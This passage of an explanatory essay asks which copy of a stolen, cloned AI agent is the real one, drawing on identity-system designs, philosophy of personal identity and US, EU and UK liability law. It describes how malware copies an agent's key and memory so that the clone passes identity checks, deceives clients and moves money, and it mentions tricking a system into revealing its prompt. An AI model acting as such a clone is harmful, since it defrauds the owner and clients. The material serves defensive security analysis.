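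### A key file combined with a memory chain

Some developers hope an agent's memory can serve as a second proof of identity. ClawHub's *MOCI* (Memory-bound OpenClaw Identity), an OpenClaw add-on, combines a key file with a record of the agent's past. Its developers promise an "unforgeable, clone-resistant identity".

MOCI sorts memories by age. It keeps the last 24 hours in full, summarises the last 30 days, and reduces the last year to key events. Anything older goes into a chain of hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data changes, and each one in the chain also covers the one before:

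```
new hash = H(previous hash + digest of a month's old memories)
```

To check an agent, a server sends it a random number. The agent signs the number together with its latest hash, and the server checks the signature and compares the hash with one it has stored. This is safer than checking the key alone, because a thief would need both the key to sign and the memories to produce the right hash.

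Maya's thief takes both, because they are in the same place. MOCI encrypts its identity file, but by default it derives the encryption key from the computer's name, the home directory, the operating system, the agent's ID and a random value. The malware copies the random value from a file in the `.openclaw` folder, and any program running under Maya's account can look up the rest, so the clone would pass both checks at 02:05.

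For roughly 11 months after a thief copies the key and a snapshot of the memory, the original and the copy could have identical hash chains. The developers argue that the chains will differ within 24 hours, because the original keeps gaining new memories, and that the server will detect a fork. But in their design, memories enter the chain only after a year, and the chain gains one hash a month. During those 11 months, both copies would be adding events that MOCI had already condensed before the theft. If the agent were less than a year old, the chain would contain only its starting value.

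Even if the chain did change every day, someone else would have to hold the hash for comparison. The current version, 0.1.0, runs entirely on the user's machine, and a shared store is only planned. With such a store, the outcome would depend on which copy reported its new hash first. The server would then quarantine both copies and alert the owner, as with a refresh token.

The theft would also damage the victim's reputation. MOCI gives each agent a trust score from 10 to 100, and up to 40 points come from an unbroken history. A detected fork breaks that history, and it stays broken even after the owner resolves the fork.

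MOCI offers better protection if the owner sets a passphrase on the identity file or keeps the key in a hardware module. If Maya typed the passphrase each time the agent started and never saved it, the copied file alone would be useless to the thief. A passphrase stored in the computer's settings so that the agent could restart overnight would be much easier to steal.

### Three ways out

Each workable way to tell the copies apart brings in something that the thief couldn't have copied from the files:

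- **A key that was never in the files.** A key in a security chip breaks the assumption that both copies can produce the same messages, although it identifies the computer and not the agent.
- **A record that the counterparty keeps.** The editor can ask about Tuesday's deadline, and a login server can recognise a used token. This works only after the copies have diverged, and only if the counterparty knows which copy he was dealing with when he made the record. The login server doesn't know, so it can detect the clone but has to shut out both.
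- **Maya's word, through another channel.** She can log in with her password, or her editor can call her. She doesn't have to prove anything about the agent's memory, because she has the authority to say which copy she wants him to deal with.

If the editor takes her phone number from a recent email, the thief may have supplied it, in which case the person who answers will confirm that the clone is the real agent.

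## Which copy is the agent

Maya can tell her editor which copy to deal with, but it is less obvious whether she is reporting a fact about the two agents or making a decision. If she is reporting a fact, she could be wrong, and the thief could claim that his copy is the real one.

Philosophers have argued about similar cases, usually involving people, for more than 300 years. They distinguish two kinds of identity. Two white billiard balls are qualitatively identical if they are exactly alike. If someone paints one of them red, it is still numerically identical to the ball it was before, because it is the same ball. At 02:00 on Monday, the thief's copy was qualitatively identical to Maya's agent. It is harder to say which copy, if either, is numerically identical to the agent she had on Sunday.

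### Memory and branching

John Locke argued in 1694 that a person's identity extends as far back as her memory. If a prince's memories moved into a cobbler's body, the resulting person would be the prince, regardless of what others thought. By this rule, any copy of an AI agent that has the original's memory files is the same agent.

Thomas Reid objected to Locke's rule in 1785 with the story of a general. As a boy, he was flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captured an enemy flag and still remembered the flogging. As a general, he remembered capturing the flag but had forgotten the flogging. By Locke's rule, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy. That can't be right, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

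Agents forget in a similar way. OpenClaw summarises long conversations and moves only recurring notes into MEMORY.md, so by June an agent may retain little from January. Later philosophers revised Locke's rule to require only a chain of overlapping memories, in which June connects to April and April to January. This accounts for forgetting, but it doesn't settle which copy is the agent, because the original and the clone each have such a chain back to Sunday's agent. If memory makes both of them Sunday's agent, they must be the same agent, yet one is working for Maya while the other collects deposits for a thief.

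Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) examines this problem through a thought experiment in which a machine records a traveller's body on Earth, destroys it and builds an exact replica on Mars. In a second version, the machine leaves the traveller alive, and he can talk to his replica by video. The replica feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself, so they are plainly two people. Parfit therefore added the condition that psychological continuity makes someone the same person only if it has not branched.

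Damon applies Parfit's condition to agents in *The Forking Question*, a blog post narrated by an agent called Rook. Rook has copied its own files to start a second agent, Bishop, and concludes from the condition that Bishop is not Rook. But the condition also excludes the Rook that kept running, because the earlier Rook is continuous with both. Near the end of the post, Damon accepts that neither is the agent that existed before the fork.

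The odd consequence for Maya is that a thief could end her agent's existence without interfering with it. If he kept the stolen files for six months and then started the clone, her agent would stop existing that day, and Maya would notice nothing.

One way to avoid this is to require continuity to have the right kind of cause. Parfit described a narrow version that accepts only the normal cause, a wide version that accepts any reliable cause, and a widest version that accepts any cause. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly proposes that a digital agent's persistence depends on psychological continuity together with a proper causal mechanism. On the narrow version, the original might count as the agent because the thief's copy was not produced by the normal cause.

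However, an agent normally continues from one session to the next because a harness reads its files from a disk, and this is true of both the original and the clone. Copying the folder is normal too, because OpenClaw's instructions tell owners to do it when they move to a new computer. The theft differs from an ordinary move only in that Maya didn't agree to it. Anyone who calls the theft the wrong kind of cause is therefore using her permission, rather than continuity, to decide which copy is the agent.

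Other philosophers tie a person's identity to the body or brain, but agents have no good equivalent. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that a single conversation with a language model may run on a shifting set of processors in several data centres, even on different continents. They conclude that identifying an agent over time has more in common with psychological accounts of identity than with physical ones. Maya's computer stays in one place, but few people would say she gets a new agent whenever she buys a new laptop.

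Parfit thought that identity mattered less than people suppose. In his view, what matters is "Relation R", meaning psychological connection and continuity with the right kind of cause. It can hold between one person and two successors, and Parfit suggested that having such a successor might be about as good as ordinary survival. Damon finds this comforting on Rook's behalf, but Maya does not. Relation R concerns what someone facing a split should care about, whereas she wants to know which agent may open her mailbox when a clone carries on everything about her own agent.

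Joseph Butler had raised another objection to Locke. People can remember only their own experiences, so an appeal to memory already assumes the identity it is supposed to explain. Parfit replied with the idea of quasi-memory, an apparent memory that depends causally on an experience somebody really had. In his example, surgeons give Jane copies of Paul's memory traces, and she seems to recall a storm in Venice that only Paul saw. Damon argues that all of an agent's memory is quasi-memory, since each session reads notes that an earlier session wrote. This answers Butler, but it also means that the original has no closer connection to Sunday's notes than the clone has, because both read them off a disk.

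### The closest continuer

Robert Nozick proposed in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that a later thing is the same as an earlier one if it continues the earlier one closely enough, and more closely than anything else does. He illustrated this with the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove into exile. Suppose that three of its 20 members keep meeting in Istanbul and believe that the others are dead. If they are right, they are the Vienna Circle. But if nine other members have been meeting in America all along, the American group is the Vienna Circle and the Istanbul group is an offshoot, even though the Istanbul meetings are the same in both cases.

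Nozick's closest-continuer theory explains why people might accept a clone as the agent if it were the only copy left, but not while the original is running. The theory has two weaknesses when an agent is stolen. At 02:05 on Monday the copies are equally close, and a tie means that neither is the agent. After that, the result depends on what counts as closeness. If it is memory, a clone with complete files can be closer than an original that has lost some. If it is service to Maya, the original is much closer. Nozick left the weighting open, so someone still has to choose it.

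### Behaviour, keys and identity records

In *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, Menon (2026) is concerned with a different problem, that an agent may lose its identity when the harness compresses its conversation history. Menon cites Oliver Sacks's patient Jimmie G., who could not form new memories but still responded to music and performed learned skills. Menon argues that human identity survives such damage because memory is only one of several things that sustain it. The paper therefore proposes storing an agent's identity in six files, which cover its character, its memories, its working procedures, what it finds important, its relationships, and a fingerprint of its usual behaviour. The existing software, soul.py, has only two files, SOUL.md and MEMORY.md.

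Menon defines continuity by how the agent responds:

```
D( B(agent, t) || B(agent, t') ) < ε
```

*B* is the probability of each response to each input, *D* measures the difference between two such sets of probabilities, and *ε* is a chosen threshold. Menon claims only "functional identity", which means consistent behaviour, values and knowledge.

This is a sensible way to check whether an agent has lost its character after a crash, but it can't identify a thief's copy. An exact clone has a distance of zero, the best possible score, and all six files would be in the folder that the malware copies. If Maya moved her own agent to a new model, its responses might change enough to fail the test while the clone still passed.

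Some developers define an agent as whatever holds a certain private key, so a copy with the same key is the same agent and a copy with a new key is its offspring. This rule makes ordinary moves easy to describe and frees owners from depending on a company's database, but it works badly after a theft. If the stolen files included the key, both copies have it. If Maya then replaces her agent's key, as any security adviser would tell her to, the rule makes her agent the offspring and the thief's copy the original.

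*SoulAuth* (KunYuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source identity system that separates an agent from its credentials. Each person or long-lived agent has a permanent record, called an ActorIdentity. Keys, accounts, sessions and running programs attach to this record, and any of them can change without producing a new agent. Under two of the design's ten rules, replacing a credential does not replace the actor, and proving who an actor is does not give it permission to do anything.

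KunYuan and colleagues write that "Identity Continuity ≠ Mind or Behavioral Continuity". The system can record that events before and after a move belong to one agent, but it doesn't assess whether the agent's memory, model or behaviour still amounts to the same mind. A record can therefore continue even when everything a client would recognise about the agent has changed, and an exact copy of the mind can exist without its own record.

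SoulAuth's threat model includes stolen credentials, mainly because the system might credit a login to the wrong actor. If Maya's agent had an ActorIdentity and the thief took its key, the clone's logins would appear under her agent's record. Another rule prohibits later changes from rewriting past entries, so those logins would probably stay in the record after she replaced the key. The software is also unfinished. Version 0.1.0 passed all 61 of its active checks against the design, but nine others remained unmet, and some past events still refer to human user accounts instead of the permanent record.

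### Recorded lineage and continuation authority

Zhao and Zhao set out the most complete model of what persists in an agent. In their notation, an agent running at a given time has these parts:

```
P = (I, M, B)      persists: identity record, memory, body
E = (R, H, D)      replaceable: model, harness, host machine
S                  replaceable: chat accounts, email and other channels

running agent = P ▷ (E, S)
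```

In the triangle, *E* runs *P*, and *S* connects it to other people and services. The identity record holds the agent's name, relationships and values. The body is the agent's versioned code and its prompts, tools and policies. For Maya's agent, SOUL.md would be roughly the identity record, and AGENTS.md and any add-ons would belong to the body.

*P* may change over time, but it has to do so in a traceable way. When an agent moves to a new model or machine, Zhao and Zhao require its versions to satisfy three conditions, unless someone with authority approves a change at the same time:

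```
v_I(t+1) = v_I(t)       same identity record
v_B(t+1) = v_B(t)       same body
v_M(t) ≤ v_M(t+1)       memory continues the earlier memory
```

On Monday, the clone has the same SOUL.md and the same body, and its new notes follow on from Sunday's, so it meets all three conditions. It also has the same name, and the same identifier because that was copied with the directory. Zhao and Zhao conclude that state alone can't determine which copy continues the agent. A valid continuation also needs a recorded line of descent and continuation authority, which is the right to act as the agent's only recognised successor.

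In Zhao and Zhao's system, authority passes from copy to copy at each move. The old copy stops work, the software advances a number called an epoch, and the new copy starts under the higher number. Programs that follow the rules reject work from a copy with an old number. Zhao and Zhao tried this with an agent that had been running for some time. They moved it from a laptop to a desktop and back, replaced OpenAI's Codex with Anthropic's Claude Code, and moved its conversations from Slack to Telegram. The agent kept its identity record, memory and 22 past task numbers. In a separate test, they moved a half-finished task from a laptop to a desktop, and the copy left on the laptop then refused to restart.

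These moves were cooperative. Zhao and Zhao state that their guarantees don't cover a malicious copy with working credentials, and they didn't test one. Slack and Telegram don't check epoch numbers, and a thief can delete the check from his own copy of the software. Their model therefore identifies the original as Maya's agent but doesn't stop the clone from acting as her agent.

Two other designs store the agent's version history outside the agent. *Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026) defines continuity as an unbroken, authorised line of accepted versions. Models and tools may propose a new version, but only a separate control program can accept it. Each version can have at most one accepted successor. Even a complete stored copy has no authority if the program never accepted it.

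*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses agents that copy and rewrite themselves. Suppose an agent with a spending limit of 100 units creates two successors. If each inherits the full limit, together they can spend 200 without either breaking a rule. Zhu and Wang therefore require a forking agent's authority to be divided among its successors instead of copied. They also distinguish an agent's content from its "generation", which is one authorised lifetime of that content. Two identical copies are two generations, and each needs its own grant of authority.

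Neither team claims to know what an agent really is. He and Yu call their continuity "infrastructural". *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026), which assesses the evidence for a given change in an agent's state, makes no claim about numerical identity. The designs also assume that every important action passes through a trusted program that checks the record. Maya's mailbox and marketplace don't work that way, and OpenClaw keeps no such record for her. If it kept one in her files, the thief could copy it and add his own entries.

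### Recognition by the principal

Someone has to decide which copy to record as the agent's successor, because the copies themselves can't settle it. *A Structural Framework for Succession* (Shkrob, 2026) represents an agent's history as a diagram of its versions and the changes between them. If the two copies could swap places without altering the diagram, any rule that uses only the diagram has to accept both or reject both.

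As a simple example, −1 has two square roots, *i* and −*i*, and swapping them doesn't change whether any equation with real coefficients is true. Nothing in those equations favours either root, so mathematicians choose which one to call *i* by convention.

This goes further than the earlier finding that outsiders can't tell the copies apart by their answers. Even someone who could read every file on both machines at 02:05 would find nothing that made one copy the successor. By Tuesday the swap no longer works, because one copy has agreed a deadline with the editor and the other has accepted 12 jobs. But Shkrob notes that a difference is not in itself a reason to prefer one copy, so somebody still has to decide which difference counts.

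Shkrob's example is close to Maya's situation. Two copies replace an agent that held delegated authority, but only one is allowed to use it. Both could keep the old agent's honesty, because honesty depends on how they behave. The authority has to come from a rule outside the diagram, such as one that gives it to the copy launched under a particular deployment record.

The thief could write a rule too, and the framework doesn't determine whose rule should count. Maya has the better claim because the dispute is over the right to act for her, and she is the person who can grant it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) similarly treat AI personhood as a bundle of obligations that people confer for practical reasons.

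Recognition can also fail, because Maya can make mistakes. She doesn't know there are two copies until Wednesday morning, so if she sees one of the clone's emails in her sent folder on Tuesday, she will assume her agent wrote it. If recognition alone settled the matter, that assumption would make the clone her agent. Her decision should count only when she knows what she is choosing between. A record of what she authorised helps because it shows what she decided before anyone had a reason to deceive her, and others can consult it while she is asleep.

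### How AI systems describe themselves

The evidence suggests that agents' accounts of themselves depend heavily on wording and on the text that the harness loads, which matters if agents should have a say in which copy is the agent. In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) gave each of 16 invented identities to agents running on three versions of GPT-5.6, making 48 agents in all. Each identity included a "parent", the earlier agent it descended from. All 48 agents could name the parent when asked. When asked to describe themselves in four sentences, including where they came from, only one named the parent. In those descriptions, 14 gave their own name and 39 gave the name of the software package they were running on.

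In a follow-up with eight identities, the researchers changed the startup text's label for the software, and the number of agents that gave their own full name rose from one to seven. Each condition had only one answer, so the exact figures may not replicate. Still, a thief who controls the startup text can evidently influence how a clone presents itself. The study didn't test whether two running agents were the same one.

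*Autoreflection* (2026) examines posts by AI agents, some of which treat memory loss as a loss of identity and a security problem. It attributes the posts' reflective tone more to the harness than to the model's training text. One agent wrote, "Our identity is the API we expose to the world." By that standard, the original and the clone share an identity for as long as both can use Maya's accounts. The LessWrong post *incoherent ai identities can also be stable* describes an experiment in which models chose between descriptions of what they are, some of them deliberately contradictory. The author found that a self-description can be stable without being coherent.

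Even sincere answers wouldn't settle the matter, since both copies would claim to be Maya's agent.

### Five cases

The answers are easier to compare when something changes after the theft. In the cases below, the question is always which copy continues the agent that Maya had on Sunday:

- **Both run.** The original works for Maya and the clone works for the thief.
- **Only the clone is left.** The malware deletes Maya's files after copying them, and she has no backup.
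- **Old backup.** Maya restores last week's files on Wednesday, while the clone remembers everything up to the theft and two days more.
- **New persona.** The thief rewrites the clone's SOUL.md, and the original keeps the old one.
- **New model.** Maya moves the original to a different model, and the clone stays on the old one.

For the closest continuer, the table counts only memory, persona and behaviour.

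| Answer | Both run | Only the clone is left | Old backup | New persona | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of memory (Locke, repaired) | Both | Clone | Both | Both | Both |
| Continuity without branching (Parfit) | Neither | Clone if the original never ran again, otherwise neither | Neither | Neither, unless the rewrite breaks the clone's continuity | Neither |
| Closest continuer (Nozick) | Neither, a tie | Clone | Clone | Original | Clone |
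| Same behaviour (Menon) | Both | Clone | Both, if a week's notes change little | Original, if the rewrite changes enough | Clone, if the new model changes enough |
| Key in the stolen files | Both | Clone | Both | Both | Both |
| Key in a security chip | Original | Neither | Original | Original | Original |
| Lineage and continuation authority | Original | **Neither, until Maya authorises a successor** | Original | Original | Original |
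| Maya's informed recognition | The copy she names | Whichever agent she accepts, if any | The copy she names | The copy she names | The copy she names |

While both copies run, checks of memory, behaviour or a copied key will accept both. If the question is numerical identity, this is a contradiction, because two agents cannot both be the one original. It also doesn't help a bank decide which copy's payment to send. The copies later diverge, which *Agent Identity Fork* (ClawSouls, 2026) calls an identity fork, but each still has an unbroken history back to the original agent on Sunday.

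The old backup shows why more memory doesn't give a copy a better claim. By Locke's original rule, only the clone remembers Sunday, so it would be the agent and Maya's restored copy would not. Yet Maya may have good reasons to give up a week of notes, for instance if she suspects that someone has tampered with them. In He and Yu's design, a restored version takes its content from the old files and its authority from the present:

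```
content   = old backup, for the parts being restored
authority = whatever is valid now
```

The restored agent is a new successor to the current version, and restoring it does not reactivate cancelled credentials. Zhu and Wang add that money already spent still counts against the agent's limit. If an agent had used $600 of a $1,000 limit, restoring files from before the payment would still leave it with $400.

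The new persona is a problem for any answer that identifies the agent by its content. Suppose the thief adds a line to SOUL.md telling the agent to ask every client for payment in advance. Maya could add the same line to the original, and nobody would say that she had lost her agent. Zhao and Zhao's model handles this by treating a change to the identity record as a legitimate update if the right person authorises it. The same line can therefore preserve the agent's identity in Maya's folder but not in the thief's.

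Changing the model has the opposite effect. The original now writes differently and may make different choices, while the clone sounds just as Maya's agent did on Sunday, so the clone does better on both the behaviour test and the closest continuer test. These results reflect a real difference, and Maya might complain that her agent hasn't been the same since the update. But she would be complaining about qualitative sameness, as people do when they say a friend has changed, and would hardly conclude that her agent now belongs to the thief.

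The deletion is the hardest case for lineage and authority. The only copy with a year of Maya's working notes is running on a thief's server, yet the lineage answer implies that her agent no longer exists. If the police seized the server and returned the files, and Maya checked them and put them back to work, it would be natural to say that she had her agent back. On the lineage account, however, she would have authorised a new successor with memory that a thief had held.

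The agent's role is like a post in an office. Between the deletion and Maya's decision, the post is vacant, although someone with all the right experience exists. The comparison makes the verdict less strange, but it also shows that lineage and authority determine who holds the post, while Locke and Parfit were asking about the person who might fill it.

### The same character but not the same agent

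One conclusion that suits most of these cases is that the clone is the same character as Maya's agent but not the same agent. Zhao and Zhao supply its main premise in a heading, "Copying memory does not copy authority". In full, the argument is:

1. An agent acts for a principal, and only the principal can authorise it to do so.
2. Maya authorised the deployment on her own computer and never authorised the thief's.
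3. Copying the agent's files doesn't copy her authorisation.
4. So the clone is not Maya's agent, even if it has the same memories and persona.

A critic can accept every step and still object that the argument shifts between two senses of "agent". In computing, an agent is a program that uses a model and tools to carry out tasks, while in business it is someone who acts on another's behalf. The premises are about acting for Maya, so they show that the clone is not her representative, but not that it is a different program or character from the one she had on Sunday.

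The critic can also point out that an agent can lose and regain authority while remaining the same agent. If Maya suspended her agent for the summer and withdrew all its permissions, it would still be the same agent in September. The clone's lack of authority therefore can't prove that it is a new agent.

This objection succeeds against the argument as many people would read it. The best reply is to drop the ambiguous word and separate two questions. The clone plainly has the same character as Sunday's agent at the start, judging by its files and behaviour. But it doesn't hold the position of Maya's agent, because that depends on what she authorised. Resemblance doesn't give it that position, just as a club treasurer's identical twin doesn't become treasurer by having a perfect copy of the accounts. Shkrob draws a similar distinction between having a property, being recognised as having it,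 and being authorised to hold a status.

Parfit gives a reason to think that the reply leaves little unanswered about whether the clone is *really* the agent. Suppose a club disbands, and years later some of its members start meeting again under the same name and rules. Someone who knows exactly who met, when and under what rules has nothing more to discover about whether it is the same club. Parfit called such questions empty. The conflicting rows of the table suggest that the question of the clone's identity, apart from any role, is empty too. People who believe in a soul or some other deep fact about persons would disagree about humans, but nobody has proposed anything of that sort for an agent's text files.

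The question about Maya's authority, by contrast, has a factual answer. It depends on what she set up, what she approved and when, and a record kept outside the stolen files could settle it. Her editor and her bank need that answer before they act.

But authority alone doesn't pick out a single copy, because Maya could start a second copy on a rented server herself and let both work for her. She would then have two agents, and to make one of them the successor to Sunday's agent, she has to give it continuation authority specifically. She can also decline to choose and divide the work between them, as in Zhu and Wang's forks, provided the spending limits still apply to both combined.

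Authority also differs from access. The clone has no right to act for Maya, but her services will carry out its requests until she revokes its tokens. The clients who hired it could not have known that she never authorised it.

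## Who answers for what a stolen agent does

The thief is legally responsible for everything his clone does, but Maya may never find him, and if she does, he may have no money. In practice, the loss usually falls on Maya, on the people who dealt with the clone, or on the services that carried out its requests.

Suppose Maya lives in Massachusetts. On Monday, the clone accepts a $500 translation job through her marketplace account, and the client pays $250 in advance. The clone then sends $1,000 from her payment account to the thief. Contract and agency law determine whether Maya owes the client a translation, and payment law determines who loses the $1,000.

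### Whether the contract is Maya's

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. *Section 9* of the Massachusetts version attributes an electronic record or signature to a person "if it was the act of the person". Proof can take any form, including evidence that a security procedure worked.

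The drafters' commentary treats an automated program as a tool of the person who uses it, so contracts that the original agent makes are Maya's. The text of Arizona's *44-7009. Attribution and effect of electronic record and signature* expressly includes acts of "the person's electronic agent." The client could argue that the clone is also Maya's electronic agent because it has the same files. This argument is weak if a tool belongs to whoever uses it, since the thief runs the clone and Maya doesn't know it exists.

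The client can show that the marketplace accepted a valid token. According to the commentary, such evidence may be necessary to overcome a claim that a hacker intervened. But after a theft, it proves only that someone had the token, and Maya can respond with evidence of the malware. A Maryland rule for software and similar contracts, *Determining attribution*, expressly puts the burden of proof on the party who wants to attribute the act to someone else.

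The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a newer model law, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in 2024 as a template for national legislation. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that Article 7 covers how to attribute a system's output to a person and leaves authentication and liability to other rules. By default, an act is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, controlled it and benefited from it, and when an agent is stolen, all three point to the thief.

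The default applies only if the parties haven't agreed on their own procedure, and the rules of a platform that both have joined can count as an agreement. So if the marketplace's terms make users responsible for everything that happens in their accounts, the contract may bind Maya after all.

An optional Article 8 might then help her, because it covers unexpected acts, including those caused by third-party interference. It prevents the client from relying on the clone's acceptance if Maya could not reasonably have expected it and the client knew or should have known that she didn't. A client who hires a translator with a 4.9 rating at an ordinary price has no reason to suspect anything, so he could still hold her to the contract. He would have a weaker case if the clone had offered to translate a whole novel overnight for $5.

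UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce protects recipients further by sometimes letting them rely on a message even after proof that an unauthorised person sent it. This protection ends once the supposed sender has told them the message wasn't hers and they have had reasonable time to act.

### Apparent authority

Even if accepting the job wasn't Maya's own act, agency law might hold her to it. Someone has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes that he may act for a principal, and the belief comes from something the principal said or did. If a shop dismisses its buyer without telling its suppliers, for example, it may have to pay for goods he orders afterwards.

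The client would argue that Maya opened the account, connected an agent to it and let that agent accept jobs. Maya would reply that she vouched only for her own agent, not a thief's copy. She has the better argument, because otherwise any good enough forgery would bind its victim. But the client's position is stronger than in an ordinary forgery case, since Maya chose to deal with clients through an account where the two agents look identical. No court appears to have decided this question about a copied AI agent.

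Maya's own conduct matters more under a related rule called estoppel, which is set out in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US agency law. Under this rule, she could become liable to someone who relied on a false belief that he was dealing with her if she carelessly caused the belief, or if she knew about it and failed to take reasonable steps to correct it.

Leaving tokens in plain text might count as careless, although OpenClaw stores them that way by default. Failing to warn the 12 clients after Wednesday morning would be harder to excuse. If she doesn't warn them and one pays a second instalment on Thursday, she may have to compensate him. She could also adopt the contracts by choosing to do the translations and keep the fees, perhaps to protect her rating.

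If Maya isn't bound, the client has to recover his $250 elsewhere. The payment doesn't count as unauthorised, because he made it himself. If he used a credit card, he can dispute the charge when the translation doesn't arrive, and the card network may take the money back from the marketplace or from Maya's account.

### The $1,000 payment

Regulation E, the main US rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, is much more favorable to Maya. It covers banks and other companies that hold consumers' accounts, according to the *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator.

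A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it "without actual authority" and the consumer receives no benefit, according to the definition quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021). Apparent authority isn't enough to authorise a transfer, so it doesn't matter how closely the clone resembled Maya's agent.

There is an exception if the consumer gave the person an "access device", meaning a "card, code, or other means of access" to the account (Consumer Compliance Outlook, *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*). A token probably qualifies. But Maya gave hers to her own agent, and the thief stole it with malware, so the exception shouldn't apply to him.

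Maya would have more difficulty getting her money back if her own agent had sent $1,000 to the wrong person. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), published by a company that sells payment-dispute software, explains the official reading of the exception. A consumer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person overspends, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Regulators haven't decided whether an AI agent counts as such a person. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that banks may bear the risk of agents' mistakes, and the Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) says the existing protections have "an uncertain application" to payments by agents. Maya therefore has a clearer claim after a theft than after a malfunction, provided she can show which of the two happened. The law requires the payment service to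 prove that she authorised the transfer, but the service's log may show the same token in either case.

How much Maya loses depends on when she reports the theft. The clone has sent the thief $3,000 by Wednesday morning. If she tells the payment service by the end of Friday, within two business days of finding out, she loses at most $50 and the service covers the other $2,950. If she waits a week while the clone keeps sending money, her share can rise to $500. If she still hasn't reported it 60 days after the statement that shows the first theft, she can lose everything the thief takes after that date, though her stolen refresh token would expire before then.

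These limits apply no matter how carefully she protected the token. Under the official interpretation, even a customer who writes her PIN on her card keeps the same protection.

However, Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, and Maya's clients pay their fees into this one. If it is a business account at a bank, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code may apply instead. Under it, a business customer can bear the whole loss if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. The customer can avoid this by proving that the thief didn't get access from them or from a source they controlled. Maya can't prove that, because the malware copied the token from her own computer. She could therefore lose $3,000 instead of $50, even if she had been careful.

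For credit cards, Regulation Z also limits the cardholder's loss to $50. But a charge counts as unauthorised only if the person who made it had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority", as Chargeflow explains. The card issuer could therefore make the same argument as the marketplace client.

| Rule | Who probably bears the loss | Does Maya's care matter? | Does prompt notice matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
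| UETA section 9 | Client | Only as evidence | No fixed deadline |
| UNCITRAL's 2024 model law, where a country has enacted it | Client, **or Maya if the marketplace's terms say so** | Depends on the terms | A client she has warned can't rely on later acts under Article 8 |
| Apparent authority and estoppel | Client | Yes, carelessness can make her liable | Yes, silence can make her liable for later losses |
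| Regulation E (personal account) | Payment service, except for $50 | No | **Yes, delay can cost her $500 or more** |
| Article 4A (business account) | **Maya** | Little, if the token came from her computer | Mainly to stop further transfers |
| Regulation Z (credit card) | Card issuer, except for $50, if the clone had no apparent authority | Possibly, through apparent authority | She owes nothing for charges after notice |

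### New rules for agents

According to Chargeflow, no law in force in the US, EU or UK in November 2026 was written for purchases by AI agents. Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make cardholders responsible for the actions of an "Agentic Payment Provider" but add no new dispute procedure. The responsibility rule might count against Maya if the clone bought something through a provider she had signed up with, but it would be less relevant if the clone used her card details directly.

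The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would let consumers decide how freely an agent can make contracts for them. They could require it to ask before every purchase. A clone couldn't get past this check if the question went to the owner's phone. The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament and Council have yet to take positions on it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). According to Chargeflow, the proposal leaves the validity of contracts to national law and covers agents that businesses offer to consumers. It might therefore not help someone who runs open-source software on her own computer.

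In the UK, payment providers usually bear the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, so how careful Maya was would matter more there than under Regulation E. The Treasury has asked whether the rules on consent and liability need to change for agents. Its consultation closed on 6 October 2026, and it had not published a response by 16 November.

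Businesses could also settle the question by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted standard terms, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 version.

### Which crimes the theft involves

The copying fits computer-misuse law best. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The thief committed this offence at 02:00 on Monday, whether or not he ever started a clone. He probably commits it again when the clone uses a stolen token to enter Maya's mailbox. Deceiving clients online to get their deposits is wire fraud.

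Laws against ordinary theft may not apply to copying an agent. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), an English court held that a student who took an exam paper, intending to return it, had not stolen the confidential information in it, because information was not property under the Theft Act. Maya's thief also left her with all her files, so may not have deprived her of any property.

Identity-theft laws protect people. The federal offence covers using another person's name, account number or similar identifier to commit a crime, so it covers a thief who poses as Maya but doesn't protect an agent's persona as such. Someone who stole the Moltbook agent KingMolt and posted under its name without mentioning its owner would be harder to prosecute, though the agent's stolen key might count as an identifier of the owner.

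Trade-secret law can cover information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. Maya's client list and rates are better candidates than her SOUL.md, which is mostly OpenClaw's public template. A company's carefully developed system prompt is a stronger candidate. In a 2025 lawsuit, the medical AI company OpenEvidence accused a competitor, Pathway Medical, of stealing trade secrets by tricking OpenEvidence's system into revealing its prompt. If Maya sued, the thief could argue that plain-text files on an ordinary computer were not reasonably protected.

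Data-protection law may give Maya duties as well as rights, because her agent's memory contains facts about other people. If she lived in the EU, she would be responsible under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for the client data she keeps for work. She would have to report the theft to the regulator within 72 hours of discovering it, by 09:00 on Saturday, unless it was unlikely to put anyone at risk. She would also have to tell clients who faced a high risk, such as the one whose divorce is in her notes. US state laws typically require notice only for particular kinds of data, such as Social Security or bank account numbers, so the same client might never hear about the theft.

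These laws leave a gap if the thief sells the persona and memory files, without any tokens, to someone who uses them to run his own clone. The buyer never broke into Maya's computer. He may be liable under trade-secret law if the files qualify as trade secrets and he knew they were stolen, and he commits fraud if he uses the clone to deceive someone for money. But merely running the clone doesn't appear to be an offence under any of the US laws above.

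### A company for AI agents

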